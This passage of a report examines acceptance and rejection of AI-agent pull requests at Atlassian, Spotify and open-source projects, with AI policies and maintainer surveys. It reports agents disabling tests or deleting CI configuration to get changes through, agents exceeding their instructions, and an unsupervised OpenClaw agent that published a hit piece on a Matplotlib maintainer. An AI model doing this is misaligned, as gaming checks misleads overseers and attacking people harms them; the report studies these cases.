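| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

The 59% merge rate counts only work that reached a pull request. HULA wrote code for 376 issues, but engineers stopped before opening a pull request on 281 of them, and only 15% of the 376 ended in a merged pull request. Copilot would have left a visible pull request for most of these abandoned attempts. The 281 may not all be rejections, since some engineers may have lost interest or reused the code by hand.

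The researchers give no reasons for the 39 unmerged pull requests, but they surveyed 109 users. Among the 88 who described challenges, the most common were incorrect code (25 responses) and incomplete changes (17). Another 14 mentioned the effort of writing a description that was detailed enough. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue.

The issues' lack of detail was part of the difficulty. In a separate test without human help, HULA identified exactly the right files for 84% of SWE-bench Verified issues but only 15% of Atlassian's. The median Atlassian issue was about a quarter as long, and the researchers suggest that colleagues settle details in meetings and chats. Atlassian's tasks also involved more programming languages and much larger changes, so the short descriptions can't explain the whole gap.

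*Introducing HULA* says that Atlassian had merged about 900 of the agent's pull requests, but doesn't give the number opened. Atlassian (2026) describes a newer workflow in which an agent investigates whether a reported problem is real before any coding starts. If it looks like a false alarm, the agent comments on the ticket and stops. Otherwise it prepares a draft for an engineer. This should prevent some unnecessary pull requests, which would then be missing from any later count of rejections.

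### Spotify's check for changes outside the request

Spotify uses an agent named Honk to make similar changes across many repositories. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), written instructions replaced the scripts that had made these changes, while the review and merge process stayed the same.

Before Honk, Spotify's coding agent, opens a pull request, a language model compares the code with the original instructions. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that this judge vetoed about a quarter of thousands of sessions, most often because the agent had gone outside its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of the vetoed sessions, so roughly one in eight of all sessions was vetoed and not corrected. This is unusually direct evidence of overreach because the judge could compare the code with the instructions, which researchers using AIDev usually lack.

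The figure may be too high. Spotify had not formally evaluated the judge, and InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which Spotify engineers said they later found it too restrictive and moved to other checks. They also described early agents that downgraded components or disabled tests to get a change through, and rerunning the same tests wouldn't catch an agent that had disabled them.

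An agent can also follow its instructions and produce the wrong result. Spotify warns that prompts that seem simple can lead to badly wrong outcomes. A judge that compares code only with the prompt would approve code that faithfully follows a badly written prompt.

### What companies leave out

InfoQ reports that by March 2026 Spotify was merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every ten days. The merge count alone doesn't show what share of Honk's pull requests were merged or why people rejected the others. An Atlassian engineer similarly describes merging more than a hundred agent pull requests in a couple of weeks, using a product that Atlassian sells.

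Vendors' productivity figures also don't show how much work people rejected or revised. Atlassian promotes an analysis in which teams whose AI tools made the most use of its context system shipped about 64% more per developer. Anthropic, whose software Honk runs on, reports that Spotify's pull requests became 60% more frequent. Teams that adopt such tools heavily may also differ from others in many ways.

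Company benchmarks can also define success too narrowly to detect a misread request. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) counts a problem in Meta's benchmark as solved if any of ten attempts makes the failing test pass. This is a sensible measure of repair ability, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the successful attempt was the change the team wanted.

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on production software for businesses usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks. A high merge rate in that setting may partly reflect caution about what to assign. Comparing companies would require knowing how many attempts agents made (including those that ended before a pull request existed), which tasks people withheld, and why each pull request was closed.

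## Pull requests that maintainers label AI slop

A team at Atlassian or Spotify knows who started the agent whose work it reviews, but popular open-source projects also receive agent pull requests from strangers. Some maintainers now label the ones they consider worthless "slop", a slang word for low-value content produced quickly and in bulk with AI. The label doesn't necessarily mean that the code is broken. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) points out that slop can be free of false statements and still waste its recipients' time.

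*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, by Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose of the University of Namur, examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers in 76 projects labeled AI slop. It gives the most direct evidence of what maintainers dislike about agent work from outsiders, but it covers only work they had already labeled this way.

### How the researchers found flagged pull requests

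Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories on GitHub. They had noticed that maintainers often rename a pull request they consider slop, so they looked for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam". They also looked for labels (tags that maintainers attach to pull requests) with similar wording, such as "rejected ai". The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 and found 1,959. One researcher read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those from projects where "slop" meant something else.

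The remaining 1,786 are a lower bound on how many pull requests these projects considered slop. The search missed pull requests that maintainers closed silently or called slop only in a comment, as well as any that had been deleted. Seven of the 1,786 disappeared before the researchers read them, so most of the figures below cover 1,779.

The sample contains only pull requests that a maintainer flagged, so it can't show what share of agent pull requests are slop. Two projects supplied about 42% of the sample, with 454 pull requests from transformers, Hugging Face's library of machine-learning models, and 291 from click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five. The totals therefore depend heavily on the habits of a few maintainers.

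A maintainer's "AI slop" label also doesn't prove that an AI wrote the code. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the labeled pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. In the rest, maintainers inferred AI use and may sometimes have mistaken a beginner's work for an agent's.

Flagged pull requests were rare until mid-2025, with no more than about five a month. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026, then 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. Those last three months account for 56% of the sample.

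Part of the rise may come from the spread of the word "slop", which Merriam-Webster chose as its word of the year for 2025. In May 2026, 14 projects received their first flagged pull request. If more maintainers start using the label, the count will grow even if the incoming work stays the same. But AI-written pull requests also increased, at least in the largest project. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) classed about 44 pull requests a month to transformers as AI-written in the third quarter of 2025, and 167 in April 2026.

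### Small changes, usually for a known issue

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. Another 27 were still open, and the other 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. The low merge rate is weak evidence about agents in general, because maintainers seldom call a change slop if they intend to merge it.

Most flagged pull requests were small, with a median of one commit and 37 changed lines in two files. Gousios and colleagues found the same medians for commits and files in pull requests from before coding agents existed. One in twenty flagged pull requests changed more than 1,575 lines, but a size limit like BMad Method's 800 lines would have allowed most of the flagged pull requests.

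Two-thirds (66.6%) of the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue, whereas at most 15% of agent pull requests in AIDev's curated data had a recorded link. The difference may arise because outsiders looking for work often start with a project's list of open issues, while insiders can simply tell an agent what to do.

A link to an issue doesn't show that the maintainers wanted that particular pull request. In transformers, one issue called for the same mechanical change in many files, and 39 contributors each sent a nearly identical pull request for a different file. Each did part of the requested work, but a maintainer would have had to repeat the same check 39 times, and one combined pull request could have replaced them all. Hugging Face also reports that when somebody files a visible bug, ten or twenty attempts at the same fix often arrive within hours.

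The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most had opened only one, although the most prolific had opened 52. The burden therefore came mostly from many people who each sent few pull requests.

### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues read the comments on each pull request and recorded every reason that maintainers or bots gave for flagging or closing it. Two researchers coded each case and settled the categories by discussion, but did not measure how often they agreed on the reasons.

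The table sorts the maintainers' reasons into the five groups. It splits project conventions into two rows because many objections concerned the use of AI or the person who sent the change. One pull request can have several reasons, so the shares are calculated from the 1,161 stated reasons, not from the number of pull requests.

| Group | Reasons in Raskin and colleagues, with their counts | Reasons | Share of 1,161 | Share without transformers and click |
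|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unrequested change | Makes no sense 122, pointless 92, inconsistent 49, speculative 46, unreasonable size 37, trivial 5 | 351 | 30% | 32% |
| Project conventions: AI use or sender | AI policy violated 141, looks AI-generated 117, author's profile 82, opposition to AI 9, traces of AI 7 | 356 | 31% | 27% |
| Project conventions: other | Contribution guidelines violated 88, insufficient verification 67, low quality 36, issue assigned to someone else or still under debate 15, misuse of the repository 13 | 219 | 19% | 22% |
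| Circumstances | Duplicate 76, author unresponsive 20, issue already fixed 18, superseded 12 | 126 | 11% | 9% |
| Defective code | Incorrect fix 64, build failure 42, possibly malicious 3 | 109 | 9% | 11% |
| No stated reason | Unspecified 439 | 439 | | |

Defective code is the smallest of the explained groups, at 9% of the stated reasons. Without the two largest projects, its share is 11%, slightly above the share for circumstances. The most doubtful classification is that of the 122 changes that made no sense to the maintainer, which are counted as wrong or unrequested. Some were clearly misguided, such as a pull request to the monitoring program uptime-kuma that removed the CI configuration so that the build would pass. But "makes no sense" could also describe code that didn't work. If all 122 and the 49 inconsistent changes were counted as defective, the share for defects would rise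 to 24% and that for wrong or unrequested changes would fall to 16%.

The 9% probably also understates how often the code was broken. A maintainer who sees that a pull request violates the project's AI policy has no need to run it, so the 141 pull requests that violated policy could contain many bugs that nobody looked for. These counts show what maintainers objected to first, which was seldom a bug in outsiders' agent work.

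Bots gave another 160 reasons. They cited violations of contribution guidelines 79 times, usually for a missing part of the project's standard form, and flagged pull requests for looking AI-generated 54 times. A bot on refined-github, a browser extension, asks submitters to include a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested their change.

### How many had no reason

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests have no stated reason, but they count only 439 of the 1,779 as unspecified, about a quarter. Part of the gap may come from pull requests that were assigned no code. The maintainers' and bots' codes total 1,760, fewer than the number of pull requests, even though some pull requests have several codes.

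For more than half of the pull requests to be unexplained, at least 451 would need to be missing from the table, and the others would need to average about one and a half reasons each. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. "Most" may simply mean that "unspecified" was the most common category. The researchers also write that a "large majority" of pull requests were closed over AI policies or the author's profile, but maintainers gave those reasons only 223 times.

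Transformers and click account for 339 of the 439 unspecified cases. In the other 74 projects, only about one in ten flagged pull requests was coded as unspecified, whereas Nakashima and colleagues could not explain 69% of ordinary agent rejections. A maintainer who adds a label may be more willing to explain it, and the label already conveys a judgement.

### Fixes for problems that nobody had

Maintainers called a change speculative if it fixed a fault that never occurs in practice or added a feature that nobody had discussed with the project. One pull request to transformers responded to a false alarm from a static analysis tool. Another changed intended behaviour as if it were a bug. In vLLM, a system for running language models, an outsider submitted a change that the project had never discussed.

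Suppose a function in the calendar program divides a total by the number of events in a list. An agent notices that an empty list would cause a crash and adds a check. The rest of the program never passes the function an empty list. The new code works and passes every test, but a maintainer has to trace the function's uses to find out that the check is unnecessary, and later readers may wonder what it's for.

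An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still submit an unnecessary fix. If told to find and fix a bug, it is likely to return with something, whether or not the project has a problem worth fixing. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers*, the library's guide for contributors, warns that agents often focus on "theoretical bugs" of this kind. It adds that they also trust bug reports too readily, which can lead them to fix problems that don't exist. The guide advises reproducing the problem before trying to fix it, which tests whether the change is needed rather than whether the new code works.

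The guide also objects to agent pull requests that are correct. It calls a person who runs an agent and forwards its output "merely a middleman", because the maintainers could have run the agent themselves. This argument is persuasive for a routine fix to a known issue, but weaker if the sender found a problem the maintainers didn't know about or spent time checking the result.

Hugging Face has also argued that unwanted pull requests can be informative. If 28 of them separately point to bugs in the tokenizer code, that code probably needs attention even if every proposed fix is wrong. To see what could be salvaged, Hugging Face staff had agents merge hundreds of agent pull requests into a copy of its transformers library. Each of three small models then scored exactly the same on three standard tests with this copy as with the original.

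The result is only weak evidence that few of the merged changes did serious damage, because the agents had dropped or repaired some changes that failed validation, and the tests used only a small part of the library. It also doesn't show that the changes were worth having, since a pointless change would leave the scores the same too.

### How developers describe the burden

To study how developers talk about slop, Baltes and colleagues searched Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, for the phrase "ai slop" in September 2025. Claude Code sorted 1,154 posts into 15 themes, and one of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

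The most common theme was the incentives behind slop, which came up in 256 posts. Commenters mentioned people who want a busier GitHub profile in a poor job market, and companies that push their staff to use AI. The limits of the tools came up in 227 posts, and countermeasures in 226.

Many of the complaints about reviewing were that submitters left too much of the work to reviewers. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. A reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another complained that submitters were using reviewers to evaluate the agent's output and supply its next prompt.

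That last complaint helps explain why maintainers close flagged pull requests instead of asking for fixes. In the Claude Code sample, developers fixed many bugs before merging, but they had usually chosen the work themselves and understood it. If an outsider only pastes review comments into an agent, it would be quicker for the maintainer to run the agent directly.

Commenters disagreed about how reliably they could recognise AI-generated text. One called an emoji in a code comment "a guarantee" of it, while another complained about a comment that seemed AI-generated but couldn't be proved to be. Maintainers who closed pull requests because they looked AI-generated were also guessing.

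The posts show the range of complaints but not how common they are. People who write "AI slop" have already decided that it's a problem, and the search came before most of the increase in flagged pull requests. Some of the posts are about colleagues at work, whom a reviewer can't simply ignore. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a later survey of 239 reviewers, gives a better idea of frequency. Low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 60.7% of respondents and a major problem for 25.9%.

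Better models may not remove the burden of review. In a second article, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), Baltes, Cheong and Treude describe review time as a shared resource that contributors can use up with little effort. As long as a person has to check part of each contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions. They cite Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. In October 2026 he reported that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that accurate AI-assisted ones were still arriving in large numbers and were often hundreds of lines long. These are bug reports, but a project could have the same difficulty with large numbers of correct pull requests.

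### Judging the sender instead of the code

In 82 cases, maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason for flagging or closing the pull request. A typical example is a new account that opens several pull requests in a short time. In transformers, a bot checks for new accounts and for people who copy an unusually large number of repositories in one day.

These checks save time because a maintainer can make them in seconds, before reading any code. Reading the code can take a long time even if the maintainer then rejects the pull request. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who complained that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code".

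Some evidence suggests that who sends a pull request has become a better predictor of whether it is merged. Afroz and colleagues used data from 2023 and 2024 to predict what merge rates in 294 popular projects would have been in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. The actual rate for people who contributed to a project only once was 18% below the prediction, or about nine percentage points. The rate for all contributors was about 1% below it.

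This doesn't show that newcomers' work got worse by that much. If maintainers become suspicious of strangers and close their pull requests unread, the merge rate falls even if the code is as good as before. The method also attributes any unexpected change in 2025 to AI. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week, so screening them out would have removed little of the growth. The analysis counts someone who sends five bad pull requests in a week as a recurring contributor.

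Cynthia and colleagues found similar overall acceptance rates for agent pull requests submitted by a project's core developers and by more occasional contributors. But their sample excluded people who had opened no pull requests before 2025, so it doesn't show how well agents work for complete newcomers.

The Zig programming language project, which bans AI-written contributions, gives a different reason to consider who sent a pull request. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation compares reviewing to a card game in which "you play the person". Willison (2026), a programmer who discusses the essay, explains that Zig's team reviews a newcomer's first pull request mainly to help that person become a trusted contributor. Even a flawless pull request doesn't help with that if an AI wrote it. This argument assumes that people who rely on an agent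 at first won't learn the project and stay, which may be true of many but not all.

Beliefs about who wrote a piece of code can also affect how engineers rate it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) gave 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned information about the author. The engineers rated the code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed that a junior engineer had written it. The effect was small, at about 0.15 on a standardised scale for the code overall. Telling them that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings.

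Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves, and they were judging a colleague who remained responsible for the code. Open-source maintainers may react differently to a pull request from an unknown account. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which engineers more often rejected patches labelled as the work of a fully autonomous machine. Still, their own result suggests that distrust of AI-assisted code is not inevitable, and that experienced professionals can remain biased against junior authors.

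Judgements about the sender are most likely to hurt honest newcomers, including people with new accounts who wrote their code by hand and people who used an agent but checked its work. According to Hugging Face, many first-time senders are students and junior developers who think they are helping and can't tell that the agent's output is poor. Its staff considered filtering by account age or past merges and concluded that excluding new contributors would be a serious drawback. The bot in transformers nevertheless flags new accounts, and the project now asks first-time contributors in its guide not to use agents.

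Nobody has measured how often maintainers are wrong when they label a pull request AI slop. Authors protested in only 4.1% of the flagged cases, and some of them denied using AI. This doesn't show that the rest agreed with the label, because a newcomer who feels insulted can leave without replying. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* notes that about 30% of the rejected contributors surveyed by Steinmacher and colleagues said the experience had discouraged them.

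Most reviewers say they would rather judge newcomers by their behavior during the review. In the same survey, 82.4% considered a professional response to feedback highly influential in deciding whether a newcomer's AI pull request was credible, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. More than half (55.6%) would ask a suspected drive-by contributor to show that they understood the change before reviewing it. Only 12.6% would close a pull request that appeared to be unmodified AI output.

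Maintainers seem to have treated the flagged pull requests much more harshly than the survey responses would suggest. A contributor whose pull request is closed within six hours has little chance to respond to feedback. The survey's respondents may be less generous in practice than they said, but they were also thinking of newcomers in general, whereas the flagged pull requests are the ones that maintainers liked least.

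In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 71% said they were likely to close a submission without review if it had obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite or a missing approval. Fewer (58%) would use signals about the sender, such as account age and bursts of activity, to pick out submissions for extra scrutiny, and 39% would require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member.

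In their second article, Baltes and colleagues propose asking every contributor for the same evidence, whether or not they used AI. Maintainers would return an incomplete pull request with a request for what is missing, restrict only people who repeatedly break the rules, and let contributors appeal. The plan still depends partly on who the contributor is, because maintainers would ask for live explanations of the code mainly from first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had problems. It also takes more time than closing a pull request immediately. The desktop-software project Electron has a safeguard that takes less time. It uses its bot to invite people to resubmit if they think the bot closed their pull request by mistake.

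## Project rules that reject agent pull requests whatever the code

A project can decide in advance to refuse certain pull requests, however good the code is. Its rules may bar unsupervised agents, reserve some tasks for people, limit how many pull requests one person can have open, or reject all pull requests from outsiders. Of the five groups, closures under such rules belong to breaches of project conventions. Maintainers who label a pull request AI slop are instead judging a single submission.

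### An agent's speed-up for Matplotlib

On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model work unattended on somebody's computer. The pull request addressed an open issue that proposed making Matplotlib slightly faster by replacing a function called column_stack. Willison notes that the issue was labelled "Good first issue", which open-source projects use for tasks a newcomer can manage.

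The agent's first version failed CI almost immediately. In its own account, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent describes writing a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The old function places lists of numbers side by side as the columns of a table. The replacement stacks the lists as rows and then turns the table on its side, which gives the same result as long as every input is a simple list. But in one place, Matplotlib adds a column of zeros to a table with 19 rows and three columns. The replacement can't stack a row of 19 zeros on rows of three numbers, so the program stops with an error.

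The pull request later became much smaller. In *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Fuqua describes a change to three files that saved perhaps 25 microseconds per call, and considers the code sound. The closure didn't depend on the code, so it isn't evidence of whether the code was sound.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, closed a pull request after seeing that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he calls the closure routine. Matplotlib required a "human in the loop" for new code, meaning a person who could show that they understood the change.

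The project also had a reason to keep this issue for people. Fuqua summarises a comment by another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, who explained that good first issues exist so that newcomers can learn how to work with the project. Hoffmann added that agents make code easy to produce, while a few core developers still have to review it by hand. The issue was a request for faster code, but most of its value to Matplotlib lay in a newcomer learning by writing that code, which could not happen if an agent completed the task.

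### Could the agent have known the rule?

Shambaugh told the agent that the contributing guide, the project's README, and the comments on the issue would each have led it to the rule and the reasons for it. Earlier and later versions of the guide only partly support this claim.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* for version 3.10.7, released in October 2025, asked people who used AI to fully understand their changes and be able to explain them. It didn't ban agents or reserve good first issues for humans. It described those issues as "particularly suited for new contributors", which, taken literally, included an agent that had never contributed before.

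Matplotlib's AI policy included a stricter rule by 23 February 2026, when developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to copy the policy. The text they circulated, which survives in a reply from a participant named Jehudi, strictly forbade posting AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents. Matplotlib could have adopted this wording before 10 February or in response to the incident. If the wording was already in place, the agent broke a published ban. If not, the agent had to infer the ban from a rule about understanding one's own changes and from whatever people had written on the issue.

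Under the June 2026 edition of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, agents may not open issues or pull requests or post comments, and maintainers will close any AI-generated pull request for a "good first issue". The form for new pull requests also includes a question about whether the contributor used AI.

The agent could therefore probably have discovered that Matplotlib expected a person to take responsibility for each change. It is less clear whether it could have known that this issue was off limits. But even if the agent had understood the guide perfectly, its pull request would have been unacceptable because nobody was supervising the work. It would have had to leave the issue alone or ask its operator to take over.

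The operator was in a better position to prevent the breach. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the anonymous operator had set the agent up to find repositories, write code and open pull requests on a schedule, and admitted to giving it "very little guidance" from day to day. This setup already broke Matplotlib's rule before the agent chose an issue.

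### The agent's attack on the maintainer

After the pull request was closed, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice in a blog post, which it linked to from the pull request. It had searched his past contributions and found that he had submitted performance improvements himself, which it presented as hypocrisy. It also speculated that he felt threatened by AI and, according to Shambaugh, presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology.

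The operator came forward in mid-February and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh believes the denial. The operator released the agent's instructions, which included directions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Fuqua quotes the agent's argument as "Judge the code, not the coder." That would be a good principle if Matplotlib wanted only code from a contribution, but it also wanted a new contributor who might stay and somebody who could answer questions about the change later.

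### Apache DataFusion's backlog

Matplotlib could deal with a single agent by closing one pull request, but Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, had hundreds to deal with. Andrew Lamb, one of DataFusion's maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled.

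One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, or about one every 15 minutes. Few people could carefully check changes to a database engine that quickly. Other accounts submitted work to more than 20 repositories within 30 days. Lamb can't see the prompts, but he infers that most of the new pull requests came from short ones and that hardly anyone had read the results.

Lamb's main complaint is about AI-written code that works but has the wrong aim. Often the agent has misidentified the problem, fixed something that troubles no user, or treated a symptom and not its cause. He says all three are also common in human pull requests. He doesn't count them, so his account can't show what share of DataFusion's rejections they explain.

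Lamb thinks that most people who send agent pull requests mean well, and may simply have told an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), published in October, describes the typical result as a long explanation of the code with little about the problem it solves.

### What DataFusion changed

The project first limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb reasons that this makes people decide which of their changes matter most. The person who opened 12 in one night would have had to leave out nine or submit them as drafts. But closed pull requests don't count toward the limit, so quick rejections let a contributor open more. Lamb gives no figures for the limit's effect.

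DataFusion also added an instruction to its AI policy for agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers began closing unsupervised ones sooner. An agent that reads the policy may comply. When an agent doesn't, maintainers have to guess from the account's behaviour whether a person is involved.

The project wrote a script that identifies "prolific authors", who probably put little effort into each submission. Maintainers now close these authors' pull requests much more readily if they don't answer review comments or if their replies are obviously unedited agent output. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but he came to feel that such contributors were in effect stealing his attention.

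Only one of the changes has a measured effect. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts DataFusion, used to have enough computing capacity to start CI checks within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion moved the tests for outside pull requests to each contributor's own copy of the project, where they use the contributor's GitHub allowance, and the time needed for CI on the main repository fell to minutes. This helped everyone waiting for a test result but didn't reduce the amount of code people had to read.

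Lamb himself now asks for changes far more often, even on pull requests that somebody else has approved, because some maintainers seem to approve work on the strength of an agent's review alone. He gives three examples:

- In one pull request, long comments obscured the code. Lamb asked the author to read them and put them in their own words, and the addition shrank from 1,526 lines to 1,164.
- Another began with more than 1,200 changed lines that made a change in behaviour hard to verify. The merged version had 191.
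- Several authors had sent patches for subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for one new kind of query and introduced bugs that produced wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution.

The subquery patches had bugs, but fixing each patch would still have left the project with many unwanted special cases.

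On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still rising, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. The backlog might have grown faster without the new rules, but their overall effect is unknown because there is no comparable project that left its rules unchanged.

### AI policies in popular projects

Few popular projects have a written AI policy that researchers could find. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found policies in 118. They checked contribution guides and files with names such as AI_POLICY.md.

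| What the policy does | Projects | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouragement | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids them | 26 | 22% |
| Asks contributors to disclose AI use | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a human in the loop | 88 | 74% |

The first three rows add up to the total, and the last two overlap with them. A project can welcome AI and still refuse an agent's pull request. For example, the makers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, support using AI for coding but don't allow autonomous agents. Hugging Face's transformers is also in the "welcome" row, though its maintainers ask first-time contributors not to use agents. An unsupervised agent like MJ Rathbun would therefore be unwelcome in most of the 118 projects, including many that count as friendly to AI.

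The policies of the 26 projects in the third row range from mild discouragement to a complete ban. Mastodon, the social network, prefers human interaction and generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted work. PostgREST, which connects databases to the web, expressly forbids it. The photo-storage project immich explains its policy by saying that AI-written code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth with reviewers.

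At least one of the 60 projects in the disclosure row, Electron, only encourages contributors to name their AI tools, though Hora and Robbes describe the whole group as requiring disclosure. Other policies ask for disclosure if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the change, without defining either word. A contributor who let an agent write the tests could reasonably read such a rule as requiring disclosure or as not requiring it.

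Many of the other 882 projects had no contribution guide, and the search could have missed a rule that appears only on a separate website or in the form for new pull requests. An agent that finds no policy therefore can't safely conclude that a project accepts agents' work.

Several scientific Python projects have rules about who may submit code. Under NumPy's *AI Policy*, an agent may not write code and open the pull request by itself. A person has to check the code and submit it. An agent's pull request can therefore break the policy even if the same code could be acceptable from a person who had read it. Maintainers can't see whether anyone checked the code, so they depend on contributors to be honest about it.

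Contributors are not always honest about their AI use. SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, added a question about AI use to its pull request form. About a week later, a participant in *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* reported that most new pull requests included some kind of answer, but that people often seemed to understate how much AI had done.

### Projects that take no outside pull requests

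Some maintainers have stopped trying to tell good outside pull requests from bad ones. GitHub's repository settings let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators or turn them off. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) lists tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, and Flue, a framework for building agents, among the projects that refuse pull requests from outsiders.

Flue automatically closes every outside pull request but keeps the idea behind it, turning a bug fix into an issue and a proposed feature into a discussion. The maintainers then decide whether they want the change before anyone spends time checking whether the code works. If they want it, they can have their own agents write it. This process discards the outsider's code, even if it was correct.

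These projects still accept work from some agents. Vercel, a web-hosting company, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. It built a chain of agents in which one reproduces a bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. Vercel says that within four weeks these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. Lars Grammel, an engineer there, explained that the team comes to trust a particular agent with a particular prompt once it has a record of successful fixes. An outsider's agent has no such record with the team, even if it runs on the same model.

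Vercel's figure is a share of merged work, not a merge rate, because it leaves out the agents' pull requests that people rejected. Still, it suggests that maintainers care at least as much about control over the agent and its task as about whether an AI wrote the code.

### What the rules cost

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows into apps, gives the strongest testimony for accepting outsiders' AI-assisted work. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve some use of AI. The early ones were often superficial patches, but most from the past year have been roughly right. Bug reports that he might never have found time to fix now come with a working starting point.

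De Icaza treats each pull request as proof that a real user ran into a real problem. That is hard to reconcile with DataFusion, where some accounts appear to have run agents on any repository they could find. The two projects may attract different people. Someone who sends a patch to SwiftTerm has probably used it in an app, and Lamb also ranks pull requests from actual users highest. The two maintainers disagree more about how many of the contributions they receive are valuable than about which kinds are.

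De Icaza also uses his own money to have Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line, and he says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears, he may finish an important fix himself. He concedes that this is harder to organise in a large project whose few core maintainers are already overstretched.

He objects to strict rules because of his experience with the game engine Godot. He submitted a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI policy. His team has some 60 to 80 such improvements and can easily keep them in its own copy of the engine, where nobody else benefits. He argues that a rule about how people write code punishes those who admit to using AI and encourages others to keep quiet. The understated disclosures at SymPy fit that concern,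 though people there faced no ban.

In the NuttX debate, Jehudi said of the Matplotlib policy that a person might write code by hand and use AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English isn't their first language. A ban on anything posted through an agent would apply to that person too. Jehudi proposed warning contributors that low-value submissions could lead to a ban, which would let maintainers punish bad use without banning good use.

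Much of the harm falls on newcomers, but the two projects treat them in opposite ways. Matplotlib closes agents' pull requests partly to keep easy tasks for newcomers to learn on. Lamb used to give new contributors priority, but now puts them behind users, earlier contributors, work that others have already approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Without that order, he says, longtime contributors may wait weeks for a review. He accepts that people can't build a record if nobody reviews their first attempts, but is confident, without offering evidence, that motivated ones will find a way.

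*Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* suggests that SciPy, another scientific library, stop first-time contributors from using AI to write code. Jake, who posted it, worried about putting off valuable newcomers. One reply argued that effort matters more than experience or AI use, since people can send careless changes on their hundredth attempt and without any AI. A rule against low-effort work would be fairer to a careful beginner, but a maintainer would have to read the change before applying the rule.

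### What happens to merge rates

A merge rate usually depends on how often agents produce acceptable work and how strictly maintainers judge it. Rules that reject pull requests regardless of the code also affect it. Suppose a project receives 100 agent pull requests a month from outsiders, and its maintainers would merge 50 if they read them all. The table shows how the merge rate changes under different rules when the agents remain equally good.

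| Situation | Agent pull requests opened | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers read everything | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| They close 40 from unsupervised agents unread, including 20 good ones | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The people behind those 40 stop sending them | 60 | 30 | 50% |
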